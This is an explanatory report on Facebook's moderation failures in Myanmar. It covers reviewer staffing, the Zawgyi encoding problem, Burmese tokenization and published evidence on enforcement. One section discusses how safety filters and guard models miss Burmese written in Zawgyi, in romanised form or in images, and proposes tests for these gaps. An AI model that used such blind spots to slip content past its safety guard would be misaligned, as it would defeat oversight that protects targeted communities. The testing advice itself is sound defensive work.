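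The warnings became more specific. Through most of 2014, researcher Matt Schissler gave Facebook examples of hate speech and fake accounts, including a page whose title promised genocide against all Muslims. Facebook removed that page. In March 2015, Schissler spoke to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters. Two months later David Madden, who had founded the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, spoke there too and showed a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi in a Muslim headscarf, which in Myanmar was a way to attack her as a friend of Muslims.

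Facebook responded to some of this, but it relied on outsiders' knowledge of Burmese case by case while its own team remained tiny. It took down individual pages, and its staff joined a private group where activists could raise problems. After the Mandalay riots, it agreed to let the government report false news by email. But Chris Tun, a consultant who helped arrange this, said officials had to translate the Burmese posts into English before Facebook could assess them. In July 2014 Garlick promised to speed up the translation of the rules into Burmese, but it took another 14 months.

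A dispute over chain messages later made this dependence public. In September 2017, while the army was burning villages in Rakhine, messages on Facebook Messenger warned both Buddhists and Muslims to prepare for a confrontation on 11 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, cited the episode in a Vox interview as a success for the company. "Our systems detect that that's going on," he said, as quoted in Entrepreneur.

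Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) answered Zuckerberg in an open letter: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." The groups had emailed people they knew at Facebook on 9 September, when the messages had already been circulating widely for three days. The matter reached Zuckerberg more than four days after the messages began circulating. By then they had reached thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands, and had led to at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed. Messenger in Myanmar had no way to report a message, and the groups knew of no Burmese-speaking staff at Facebook they could contact. They wrote that they had been lucky to have a confident English speaker with the right connections.

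In an emailed reply, Zuckerberg apologised for not making the groups' role clear and said he had meant to highlight the software Facebook was building, according to The New York Times' *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology*. He did not repeat the claim that Facebook's systems had detected the messages, so there is little reason to doubt the groups' version.

He also wrote that Facebook had added "dozens more" Burmese reviewers. The groups objected that this described the company's spending and not its results. In their second letter, which The New York Times also printed, they asked how many reports Facebook received from Myanmar, how many led to removals and how long they took. They wanted reviewer numbers as full-time equivalents, counting only people who worked on Facebook itself. Their own monitoring suggested that Facebook reviewed most reported posts shortly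 after 48 hours, which would have been too slow for the September messages.

### A shortage of people or of priorities?

Facebook could have afforded more reviewers. Those in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so the wages of 100 reviewers came to at most $1.2 million a year. Even if Accenture's fees, managers and offices had raised the total to ten times that, it would have been less than 0.1% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion.

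Facebook had more trouble finding suitable people than paying them, particularly because it recruited only outside Myanmar. But it increased the number of reviewers from about 60 to 99 in the five months after June 2018. By then UN investigators had publicly criticised the company, and US senators had questioned Zuckerberg about Myanmar. This rapid hiring under pressure suggests that Facebook could have found more than four people in 2015.

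Facebook had about 1,200 moderators in Germany, where hate speech laws require close review. Jes Petersen, the chief executive of Phandeeyar, calculated that Myanmar would need around 800 for the same ratio. Myanmar had no comparable law to make Facebook hire them.

The Facebook Papers contain figures on spending, but for misinformation, not hate speech. According to a 2020 summary described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), 84 percent of the company's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16 percent to the rest of the world. The New Zealand Herald gives 87 and 13 percent, and calls this the budget for developing detection software. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) describes the 13 percent as a share of staff hours, and reports that 90 percent of users live outside the United States. The three reports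 differ on what the percentages measure, but on either split an American user got roughly 50 to 60 times as much of this work as the average user elsewhere.

None of these figures is specific to Burmese. The Associated Press found that by 2020 Facebook listed Myanmar as a "Tier 1" at-risk country and treated Burmese as a priority language. Even so, Platformer reports that Facebook had no misinformation classifier for Myanmar that year. A hate speech classifier typically took a year to build after a country became a priority, so prioritizing a country late could not help much in an emergency. The note of May 2019 also warned that outsourced review was over budget and that the company would have to reduce its capacity, so reviewers were scarce partly because of how much Facebook had decided to spend on them.

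Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking of countries. She told Platformer that under the UN's principles for business, a company should weigh how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether the company can do anything effective about it. A spokeswoman said that native speakers were reviewing posts in more than 70 languages and that the company had hired more people with experience of Myanmar. Facebook also has users in more than 150 countries and can't staff all of them equally.

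Ranking countries by risk is a reasonable way to use a limited team, but Facebook began to develop this approach only in 2019, so it can't explain the staffing of 2015. If the company had ranked countries this way in 2015, the violence of 2012 and 2014 should have put Myanmar near the top. A former employee told Amnesty International that Facebook was reluctant to hire staff for every country and "so they only staff 'important' countries".

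Wynn-Williams goes further and alleges that managers were "deeply unconcerned" about the company's role in Myanmar. If that is true, Facebook was negligent and not just slow, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Facebook whistleblower alleges "careless" management failed Myanmar*. Facebook admits only to being slow. The record of warnings makes it hard to argue that the company did not know, but it can't show what individual managers thought.

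### What hiring could not fix

More reviewers would have shortened the delays and produced more training labels for a classifier, but they would not necessarily have made good decisions. Rio told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that moderation errors rose visibly in the third quarter of 2018, just as the team was growing. She pointed out that reviewers in Ireland needed permission to work there, so most came from the diaspora and many had not lived in Myanmar since the country came online. They could read Burmese but might not know the slang, rumours and public figures of the previous five years. One person BSR interviewed said that reviewers "need to live and breathe Myanmar".

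Facebook also had to cover more than Burmese. People in Myanmar speak over 100 languages, and Facebook did not say which ones its reviewers could read. A spokeswoman told Wired that when someone reported a post in a language the reviewers did not cover, the company worked with people familiar with it. Facebook had handled Burmese similarly in 2014, when a report had to wait until the company found someone who could read it. A speaker of Shan or Karen could therefore still face that wait after Facebook had hired 99 Burmese reviewers.

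Reviewers with local knowledge can also share local prejudices. Hostility to the Rohingya was common among teachers, politicians and religious leaders, and reviewers came from the same society. In the memoir *Careless People*, as summarized on Kris Yotam's wiki, Wynn-Williams alleges that one of Facebook's two Burmese moderators let hate speech through and removed posts in support of human rights. She says that the company dismissed her concerns. The allegation is hers alone, but with only two reviewers, one person's bias can decide half of all cases, and there may be no one else awake to check them.

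A bigger team allows a second opinion. In one case that later went to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Facebook's decisions, two reviewers on Facebook's Burmese team judged the original post to be hate speech and a third upheld its removal. Such checks catch one reviewer's mistakes or private sympathies. They are much less effective against a prejudice that most of the team shares, which is why people told BSR that Facebook should hire from different communities.

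Opening an office in Myanmar would have let Facebook employ reviewers who lived there, and most of the outsiders BSR consulted wanted some staff in the country. Others feared that the authorities would threaten employees or seize equipment to get posts removed and obtain users' data. That danger grew after Facebook banned the army's commander and other senior officers. BSR was unsure whether Facebook could have banned them if it had had employees in Myanmar.

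## How did the Zawgyi encoding hinder automatic detection?

Hiring people who read Burmese gives a company more labelled posts, but a classifier can learn from them only if the same word is always encoded the same way. In Myanmar it often wasn't, because most phones stored Burmese text in Zawgyi, a font encoding that uses the code numbers of Unicode, the international standard, for different characters.

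### One visible word, two sequences of numbers

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and a font supplies the shape to draw for each one. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers, called code points, to the characters of the world's scripts. Programmers write them in base 16, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits. The code point for the Burmese letter m is 1019, or 4121 in ordinary notation.

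Burmese is written with signs above, below and around its consonants. The word "Myanmar", မြန်မာ, has three consonants (m, n, m) and three signs. The first sign adds an r and wraps around the first m, starting on its left. The second removes the vowel that would otherwise follow the n, and the third adds a long a.

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1019 (m) | 103B (r sign) |
| 2 | 103C (r sign) | 1019 (m) |
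| 3 | 1014 (n) | 1014 (n) |
| 4 | 103A (silencing sign) | 1039 (silencing sign) |
| 5 | 1019 (m) | 1019 (m) |
| 6 | 102C (long a) | 102C (long a) |

Unicode always puts the consonant before its signs, but Zawgyi puts the r sign first because it starts further left on the screen. The two also use different numbers for the r sign and the silencing sign. In Unicode, according to the Unicode Consortium's guide to the Myanmar script, 103C is the r sign, 103A is the silencing sign, and 1039 places the next consonant underneath the previous one. *Fixing Burmese*, a Google presentation (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), linked to two live searches for the country's name, and the web addresses of those searches contain exactly these two sequences.

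The Zawgyi sequence looks right on a Zawgyi phone, but in a Unicode font the same numbers appear as ျမန္မာ, with the wrong sign at the front and the second m below the n. Both encodings use the range from 1000 to 109F, so the numbers don't indicate which one the writer used, and no single font can display both correctly.

Zawgyi also has separate codes for different shapes of the same sign. Unicode uses about 80 of 160 code points for Burmese and leaves the rest for languages such as Shan and Mon, whereas Zawgyi uses all 160 for Burmese. The r sign has to be wider or narrower depending on its consonant, and fonts like Zawgyi can have up to eight codes for it. ricelang's *Zawgyi ↔ Unicode*, the documentation of an open-source converter, gives a Burmese sentence in both encodings. In Zawgyi, the r signs in that sentence have the code 107F, while the one in the word "Myanmar" has 103B. Unicode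 uses 103C for the r sign in both the sentence and the word, and assigns 107F to a Shan letter.

Zawgyi spread because it was usable before Unicode was. Unicode added the Myanmar script in 1999, but operating systems, keyboards and fonts took years to support it properly, according to *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which presents a Burmese language dataset. In Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, a technology specialist recalls that people needed information quickly after Cyclone Nargis in 2008, and telecommunications operators chose the most convenient encoding. Some manufacturers then installed Zawgyi on their phones in place of a Unicode font, and most owners could not change it. People who switched to Unicode on their own could no longer read messages from friends who still used Zawgyi.

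### What a filter misses

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. If the list has a slur only in its Unicode form, the filter misses every post that contains it in Zawgyi, even though each version looks the same on a phone that uses its encoding.

A classifier that learns from patterns of characters has a similar problem. The Burmese word for "Myanmar" has five pairs of neighbouring characters in each encoding, and only the last pair, 1019 102C, occurs in both. The classifier can't use what it learned from the other four Unicode pairs to recognise the Zawgyi version.

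Google Search had the same trouble. Carr and colleagues report that in mid-2017 a search for the country's name returned about 3 million results in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi. Google stored its index in Unicode, but 78.7 percent of Burmese queries were clearly in Zawgyi and only 0.9 percent clearly in Unicode. The encoding of the other 20.5 percent was uncertain.

Training a classifier on Zawgyi text alone would not have solved the problem, because a word in Zawgyi can be spelled several ways and look the same on screen. For example, a vowel can be stored before or after its consonant. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* (LaGrow and Pruzan, 2019), which describes the company's fix, compares this to English in which "CAT" and "CTA" read the same. A slur with one such vowel and one sign that can be encoded two ways would have four spellings. If they were equally common, 40 labelled posts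 containing the slur would provide only 10 examples of each.

Zawgyi did little to hinder the detection of exact copies. Copying and pasting a post preserves its code points, so software that matches duplicates should find the copy whether the post is in Zawgyi or Unicode.

### Detecting and converting Zawgyi

Facebook addressed the problem by adding two steps before the classifier. Software estimates which encoding a post uses and, if it is Zawgyi, converts the text to Unicode, so the classifier receives only Unicode. According to Facebook, this applied to all content from about the autumn of 2018.

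Facebook built on Google's open-source detector, which relies on the fact that some characters follow one another far more often in one encoding than in the other. An online *detector demo* shows the calculation. For each step from one character to the next, the detector computes

log(probability of the step in Unicode text) − log(probability of the step in Zawgyi text)

and adds up the results, including the steps into the first character and out of the last. A negative total points to Zawgyi and a positive one to Unicode. The probability of Zawgyi is then 1 / (1 + e^total).

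Suppose a step has a probability of 0.1 in Zawgyi text and 0.001 in Unicode text. It adds about −4.6 to the total. Two such steps add up to −9.2, which corresponds to a Zawgyi probability of 0.9999. In "Myanmar", the first step already points to Zawgyi, because Unicode words don't normally begin with a sign that attaches to a consonant.

Even a short string can be clearly identifiable as Zawgyi. Google's *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar* gives the example of the three-character string 1019 1039 1038, which has a Zawgyi probability of 0.999772. In Unicode, a consonant should follow 1039, but in this string a tone mark does.

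Converting Zawgyi to Unicode is more mechanical. For "Myanmar", the rules replace 103B with 103C, move it after the first m, and replace 1039 with 103A. They also change the other Zawgyi codes for the r sign to 103C, which merges many of the alternative spellings. Reviewers' old decisions on Zawgyi posts remain usable because conversion doesn't change what a post means.

Facebook trained its own version of the detector on public posts whose encoding it already knew. Web pages would have been poor training data because Facebook posts are shorter and less formal, with more slang and typing errors.

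To make posts readable, Facebook also had to detect which encoding each phone used. The app measured the width of a test string, which differed between encodings because some code points combine into one character in one encoding and stay separate in the other. The server then converted posts to match the phone. This helped people read and report each other's posts, but the classifier needed only the first conversion.

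### Where detection goes wrong

Some strings are meaningful in both Zawgyi and Unicode but change when converted, so no detector can always be right. Others, such as 1019 102C, the second syllable of "Myanmar", are identical in both encodings and cause no harm because the converter leaves them unchanged. Short texts are more likely to lack the evidence needed to tell which encoding was used. Facebook acknowledged that accuracy was lower for messages and comments, which are often very short. UN investigators found calls for killing in the comments under one post.

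Carr and colleagues found that the converter left most ambiguous search queries unchanged. For the remaining 3 percent, Google could search with both the original and the converted version. A moderation system could likewise score both versions of an ambiguous comment and keep the higher score, but this would require more computing and probably produce more false positives.

Posts that mix encodings also cause errors. Publishers in Myanmar often include the same text twice in one post, once in Zawgyi and once in Unicode. A detector that gives one answer for the whole post will get half of it wrong. Testing each line separately would help, but the encoding of shorter text is harder to identify.

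The most serious errors affect other languages of Myanmar. Shan, Mon and Karen use code points that Zawgyi reassigned to Burmese shapes, so detectors with hand-written rules tend to mistake these languages for Zawgyi. Google's earlier system made this mistake and mangled Mon and Shan documents by converting them as if they were Zawgyi. Facebook also used a library of hand-written rules before it adopted Google's statistical detector. Even a classifier trained on one of these languages can't process a post that a converter has mangled.

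Zawgyi can't represent these languages at all. It also doesn't support Hanifi, a script for the Rohingya language, though Unicode does (The Caravel, *Myanmar Begins Transition to International Font Encoding System*, 2019).

### The 2019 switch and what remains

In 2019 Facebook described Myanmar as the only country with a significant online presence that had not standardised on Unicode. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019) reported that government ministries finished switching to Unicode that April, and that the government told phone companies, media and developers to prepare. The national switch came at the start of October. Inquirer's *Code War* (2019) reported that volunteers in Yangon helped people switch their phones to Unicode, and that technology experts expected a period of "chaos".

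There is little evidence on how widely Zawgyi is still used. ricelang describes it as common on older devices and in content from before about 2019. *Myanmar XNLI* still called non-standard encodings a key technical challenge in 2025. Saw Aung Myin (2025) reported in a petition update that Facebook and Messenger had switched off automatic conversion between the two encodings. If so, Meta presumably thought few users still needed it. However, the update concerns what users see on screen and doesn't mention the classifiers.

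None of this shows what share of current text is in Zawgyi. New posts are probably mostly in Unicode, but old posts and web pages remain in Zawgyi unless someone converts them. Developers who collect old Burmese text to train a language model will therefore collect some Zawgyi.

### How much of the failure does the encoding explain?

Facebook wrote that the lack of a standard encoding made automatic detection harder and reporting less efficient. It also said that with Unicode, reviewers would no longer need to know how a post was encoded. These are real obstacles, and Google's experience with search supports the point about detection. But Facebook's account includes no accuracy figures from before and after conversion, and the company had reason to prefer a technical explanation.

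Burmese speakers could read the posts on a Zawgyi phone, and a reviewer in Dublin needed only the right font or a converter. The encoding therefore can't explain why Facebook had so few reviewers, or why it was slow to act on posts that activists had already found and explained.

The clash between the two encodings may also have hindered a classifier less than it seems. Of the 2017 search queries whose encoding was clear, about 99 percent were in Zawgyi. If Facebook posts were similar, a classifier trained on Zawgyi would have processed mostly Zawgyi text. The alternative spellings would still have reduced its recall, but it would have caught some harmful posts.

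Facebook could also have built a Zawgyi detector earlier, once it learned that its Burmese users wrote in that encoding. Such detectors use statistical models of which character follows which, and these models long predate Facebook. Google's detector was public by September 2018, and Facebook was running it ahead of its classifiers at about that time.

The Zawgyi encoding probably delayed useful classifiers and made the first ones weaker. It may also have reduced the number of user reports, as Su wrote. But in the years before the 2017 attacks, the larger problem was that Facebook had very few people labelling Burmese posts in any encoding. Detection rates after 2018 don't show how much each cause contributed, because Facebook was adding reviewers in the same months as it introduced encoding conversion.

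### Tokenizers and Burmese

Language models also take in text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token, rather than each character, a number. The usual method starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A Burmese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so "Myanmar" is 18 bytes in Burmese and 7 in English. The tokenizer then joins byte sequences that were frequent in the text used to build it. That text is often mostly English, so a common English word becomes a single token.

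Many tokenizers split text by a rule before joining pieces into tokens, and they never join pieces across a split. A rule that many models inherited from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode classifies Burmese vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule splits the word at each sign. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that this produces 7.58 times as many pieces of Burmese as a rule that keeps the signs attached.

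Each piece needs at least one token, so more Burmese data can't bring the token count below the number of pieces. Regmi and colleagues showed this with Nepali, which has the same problem. When they raised Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training text from 5 to 95 percent, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7 percent, compared with 33.9 percent under the corrected rule. They found the faulty rule in 63.3 percent of the most-downloaded text-generation models they could classify.

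Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, compared how many tokens are needed for the same sentences in different languages. Llama-3 is Meta's 2024 model family, and Qwen3 is Alibaba's 2025 model family.

| Language | Llama-3 tokens, relative to English | Qwen3 tokens, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 11.62 | 8.93 |
| Telugu | 8.29 | 6.99 |
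| Hindi | 2.52 | 4.42 |
| Thai | 2.19 | 2.55 |
| Korean | 1.49 | 1.63 |

Burmese had the highest ratio of the languages in this comparison, and half of its characters are marks. Adding as many as 32,000 new tokens under the old rule lowered its ratio to about 3 for both models. Adding the tokens and correcting the rule lowered it to 1.21 for Llama-3 and 1.11 for Qwen3.

Newer tokenizers are better but still uneven. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, found that the tokenizers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 all needed more tokens for Burmese than for English, and that GPT-5's was the least efficient. The gap was largest for Lao, where GPT-5 needed nearly 7 times as many tokens as for English and Gemini 3 Pro needed 2.3 times as many. Other languages of Myanmar can need even more tokens than Burmese. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for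 Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) found that the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 needed 19 times as many tokens for Shan as for English.

A guard model built on one of these language models normally inherits its tokenizer. At a ratio of 11.62, 8,000 tokens of Burmese hold only as much content as about 690 tokens of English, so a guard with an 8,000-token limit has to process longer texts in parts or ignore the rest. Checking Burmese also costs more and takes longer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on models for Southeast Asia that kept another company's tokenizer, concludes that more training data can't fully compensate for this inefficiency.

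It is less clear that cutting text into more pieces makes a model worse at understanding it. When Regmi and colleagues trained small models from scratch, correcting the rule improved their predictions of Nepali text by 4.4 percent. But when Chaudhary further trained two existing small models, the original tokenizer gave the best results. Large models also perform well when text is split into many tokens. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92 percent in mathematics in all 12 languages that Han and colleagues tested, including Burmese. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 93.2 percent in English but averaged 36.2 percent in the eight languages with the least data. Guard models are often small, so they are more likely to resemble Qwen2.5-7B, though its lower scores may be due more to scarce training data than to the tokenizer.

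### Other written forms of the same message

Zawgyi and Unicode still give a language model two forms of the same Burmese word. An inefficient tokenizer makes Burmese text longer but doesn't cause this problem by itself. The splitting rule in Llama-3 and Qwen3 cuts the Unicode form of "Myanmar" into four pieces and the Zawgyi form into three, and only the last piece is the same in both. A guard trained on one form therefore has to learn the other almost from scratch.

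Text can also vary within Unicode. Writers may put signs in the wrong order or use Western digits instead of Burmese ones, so the name of 969, an anti-Muslim movement led by Buddhist monks, can appear as either 969 or ၉၆၉. A standard procedure called NFC gives equivalent Unicode sequences a single form. Qwen3's tokenizer applies it automatically but Llama-3's does not, so Chaudhary recommends running it first. NFC doesn't convert Zawgyi, because its code points are all valid Unicode characters, and it doesn't change digits.

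People also write Burmese in Latin letters, with no single agreed spelling. The closest measurement of how this affects models is for Nepali. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the choice of spelling convention changed the number of tokens per word about as much as the choice of tokenizer did. A safety filter trained on Burmese script may have seen very little romanised Burmese, and the labelled romanised examples it has seen may all follow one spelling convention.

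An image of text contains no encoded characters, so other software has to extract the words before a text filter can check them. Any mistakes in the extracted text reach the filter too.

### Testing one set in every form

Developers can check a filter for these weaknesses without labelling anything new. They take a set of Burmese posts in Unicode already labelled harmful or safe, convert each post into the other written forms, and run the filter on every version at the same threshold. The labels still apply because the meaning stays the same.

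| Written form | How to produce it | Need for Burmese readers |
|---|---|---|
| Zawgyi | Google's converter, which works in both directions | To check a sample |
| Misordered signs | A script that rearranges the code points | To check that a sample is still legible |
| Western or Burmese digits | Automatic replacement | None |
| Latin letters | Several people retype the posts as they would in a message | To retype the posts |
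| Image | Software that draws the text | None |

Suppose the set has 200 harmful posts, and the filter catches 160 of them in Unicode but only 90 in Zawgyi. Recall falls from 80 to 45 percent. The posts are otherwise identical, so the encoding must cause the drop. Comparing the results post by post also shows which posts the filter caught in Unicode but missed in Zawgyi.

The developer should compare recall at the threshold the filter will use, not AUPRC. They also need the false positive rate for each form, because a filter that flags all unfamiliar text as harmful would have perfect recall on Zawgyi while blocking every harmless message in it.

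If the developer converts text before filtering it, they should test the converter and filter together on a sample that includes short comments, posts in both encodings, and ordinary posts in Shan, Mon and Karen. The posts in those three languages will show whether the converter damages text that was never Zawgyi.

Anyone testing a guard model should also give the same versions to the language model behind it. A guard's low recall on romanised Burmese matters less if the language model can't understand it either. The danger is a capable model that answers in a form its guard can't classify. Large models may well learn to read such text before anyone has labelled enough of it to train a small guard.

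## Did Facebook's repairs work?

Facebook's repairs worked in part. In 2018 the company found on its own several times as much hate speech in Myanmar as it had in late 2017. In a study that ended in July 2026, more than half of the hateful posts that researchers tracked disappeared within a month. But Facebook also approved advertisements that called for killing Rohingya, and it rejected almost every report the researchers filed about the posts that remained. It also mistakenly removed harmless posts about chairs and split peas, as well as a political post by an opponent of the army.

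Facebook's best-known repairs were hiring about 100 Burmese reviewers and converting Zawgyi text to Unicode. Su listed several others in August 2018. Facebook banned the nationalist monk Wirathu and the organisation Ma Ba Tha, among others, and prohibited everyone else from praising or supporting them. It added a way to report conversations in Messenger's mobile app. It also began removing false news that could lead to violence, with independent organisations helping to identify such posts.

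### The proactive rate

Facebook measured its progress mainly by the proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before a user reported it. For hate speech in Myanmar, Warofka put the rate at 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017, 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018 and 63 percent in the third. Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in that third quarter, so it found roughly 40,000 first and users reported the other 24,000.

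The improvement was probably real. In a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute (2020), Victoire Rio estimated that the 13 percent Facebook found first in late 2017 amounted to at most 2,000 to 3,000 items a month. She used the 64,000 items of the third quarter of 2018 as a ceiling for late 2017. In that later quarter, Facebook found 40,000 items first, or about 13,000 a month, so its own detection had grown at least fourfold in less than a year. Software accounts for only part of that growth, since Su attributed the gains to both detection technology and people.

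However, the proactive rate leaves out posts that neither Facebook nor a user found, so it can't show how much hate speech stayed up. That would require the total number of violating posts, which Facebook didn't give for Myanmar. The table uses three invented totals for the third quarter of 2018 and assumes that all 64,000 actions were correct.

| Violating posts in the quarter | Share Facebook acted on (recall) | Share Facebook found first | Proactive rate |
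|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64% | 40% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.4% | 4% | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 63% |

If users made one million violating posts over three months, a plausible one for every 18 users, Facebook would have acted on 6.4 percent of them while reporting a proactive rate of 63 percent.

The rate also rises when users report fewer posts. Suppose Facebook finds 500 hateful posts in a month and users report another 500, which makes the rate 50 percent. If a confusing form then cuts user reports to 125, the rate rises to 80 percent, even though Facebook finds no more than before and 375 more hateful posts stay up.

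This probably inflated the figures for Myanmar, where users reported few posts. According to Facebook's *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript* (2019), the worldwide proactive rate for hate speech was 24 percent around the spring of 2018. The rate in Myanmar at about that time was 52 percent. Facebook is unlikely to have been twice as good at detecting hate speech in Myanmar as in the rest of the world.

By the time of the call, the worldwide rate had reached about 80 percent. Four months earlier, an internal memo cited by Amnesty International had estimated that Facebook acted against about 2 percent of hate speech. The two figures are compatible because the first is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook itself found, while the second is the share of all hate speech that it acted against.

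### Removing the word "kalar"

In May 2017, three months before the army's attacks, Facebook began removing Burmese posts that contained "kalar", a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. Allan (2017), a Facebook vice president, explained in *Hard Questions* that the word has benign historic roots and still appears in many ordinary Burmese words. Facebook's policy was to remove it when someone used it to attack a person or group, and to leave harmless uses alone.

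In practice Facebook also removed many harmless uses. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists everyday words that contain the same characters, including *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain). One user tested the ban by posting that they wanted to sit on a chair, eat split pea curry and watch an Indian film, and Facebook took the post down.

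Facebook also removed posts that criticised extreme nationalism. The writer Aung Kaung Myat posted to tell his friends that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word. Facebook deleted his post too, and blocked him from posting, liking or sharing anything for 24 hours.

Facebook did not explain how it was finding the posts, but it more likely used a program that searched for the slur's characters than human reviewers. A spokeswoman quoted by Rappler said that the company's teams processed millions of reported items each week and "we sometimes make mistakes", which suggests human error. But one of the deleted posts was a pun about curing back pain. In Burmese, *ku* means "cure" and *la* turns a sentence into a question, and together they look the same as the slur. A Burmese reader would be unlikely to mistake that question for an attack on Muslims.

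One user suggested that the program check the neighbouring characters to recognise words such as "chair" and "split pea". This would have taken little work, and a list of common compounds would have prevented many of the mistakes. Facebook would still have deleted the pun and the posts that criticised the slur, because only the meaning of the whole sentence shows that the writer isn't attacking anyone. The same user, who welcomed the effort to stop nationalists, wrote the word with the symbols "@#" in the middle, presumably to keep Facebook from deleting the comment, and anyone using the word as an insult could do the same.

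The mistakes also hurt members of Myanmar's technology community who had been flagging dangerous posts to Facebook. According to Wired, angry users blamed them for the removals.

Allan acknowledged in June 2017 that Facebook had had trouble enforcing the policy, but wrote that "after further examination, we've been able to get it right". He gave no error rate. He also said Facebook was a long way from being able to rely on machine learning to assess hate speech, so it depended on users to report it. He noted that the company's worldwide removal figures may include posts taken down by mistake. A proactive rate based on removals can include these mistakes too. If a program deletes a post about a chair before anyone reports it, and nobody corrects the record, the deletion raises the rate just as a correct one would.

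### One mistaken verdict from four reviewers

People who read Burmese can make systematic mistakes too. The clearest example comes from the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* decision, about a post from April 2021, two months after the military coup. The writer discussed how to cut off the army's money and proposed giving tax revenue to a group of elected legislators who opposed the coup. In passing, the writer swore at "ta-yote", which can mean China or Chinese people, over events in Hong Kong.

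About 500,000 people saw the post and nobody reported it. Facebook found it because its software had picked a reshared copy for a sample of posts that reviewers were labelling to train a classifier.

1. A reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it.
2. An automated account called the Administrative Action Bot, which makes no judgements about content, found the original post and sent it for review.
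3. Two more reviewers judged the original to be hate speech, and Facebook removed it.
4. The writer appealed to Facebook, and a fourth reviewer upheld the removal.

The writer then appealed to the Board and asked that "someone who understands Myanmar Language" review the post. All four reviewers already belonged to Facebook's Burmese team, but the Board overturned their decision. It consulted two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, and both were sure that "ta-yote" meant the Chinese state in this post. The surrounding text was about government policy, and attacks on a country did not break Facebook's rule against hate speech.

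The reviewers probably agreed because they were following the same internal instruction. Facebook told the Board that it treats this kind of profanity as aimed at both the people and the state, unless the writer makes clear that they mean only the state. The public rules did not mention this. Facebook had some reason to be cautious, since there were reports that anti-Chinese feeling had risen after the coup and that Chinese people had been hurt or killed in an alleged arson attack on a factory. But in a language with one word for both a country and its people, the instruction also catches ordinary criticism of a foreign government. The Board recommended that Facebook make its internal guidance available in the language its reviewers work in.

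An instruction that produces the same wrong label every time does much more harm than a single wrong label among thousands of training examples, because the classifier learns the repeated error as a pattern. The usual safeguard is to have several people label each post and use the majority label, but here all four people chose the same wrong label. Measuring the classifier's accuracy might not reveal the error either. If reviewers labelled the test posts under the same instruction, the classifier would score well by repeating their mistake.

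Facebook told the Board that it had used the post as a training example of hate speech. The Board ordered the company to restore the post and to label it non-violating if the company used it in training again. It also reminded Facebook that it must apply the decision to parallel cases, which would include other posts that swear at the Chinese state. Finding those posts would again take someone who can tell from context which meaning of "ta-yote" the writer intended.

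### Eight advertisements

In late 2021, The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021) reported that, according to internal documents, the company still had trouble detecting such speech. The following year Global Witness (2022), a campaigning organisation, submitted eight advertisements containing real examples of Burmese hate speech against the Rohingya, with dehumanising language and direct calls for killing. Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them.

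Eight is a small sample, but it rules out a high catch rate. If Facebook catches a share *p* of such advertisements, and each decision is independent, the chance that it misses all eight is (1 − *p*)⁸.

| True catch rate | Chance of missing all eight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The result therefore puts the catch rate below about 31 percent with 95 percent confidence. It can't distinguish a system that catches one such advertisement in five from one that catches none. The eight decisions may not have been independent, either. If, for example, Facebook had not connected its Burmese classifier to the system that checks advertisements, that would explain all eight failures, and the experiment would in effect have tested only that connection.

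The 31 percent does not apply to ordinary posts either, because Facebook may check them differently. But advertisements should have been easier to catch. Facebook had to approve each one before anyone saw it, so it could have prevented the harm completely. The texts were also explicit enough that a reviewer would not have needed much knowledge of Myanmar to reject them, and Global Witness wrote that all of them met Facebook's own criteria for hate speech.

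Facebook did not answer Global Witness, but told the Associated Press that it had invested in Burmese-language technology and built a team of Burmese speakers. Global Witness replied that Facebook had approved the advertisements despite these improvements.

### A year of monitoring

The most detailed outside evidence comes from Human Rights Myanmar. From August 2025 to July 2026, its researchers looked for hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, the three platforms people in Myanmar use most. They found 612 posts and analysed the 232 on Facebook.

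They used a stricter definition than Facebook's. International human rights law protects a good deal of offensive speech, allows governments to restrict some of the more serious kinds and requires them to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The researchers counted a post only if they thought the law would allow or require a restriction. To decide, they applied the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework with six criteria:

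- the social and political context
- the speaker's position and influence
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the statement
- how widely it spread
- how likely it is to lead to harm, and how soon
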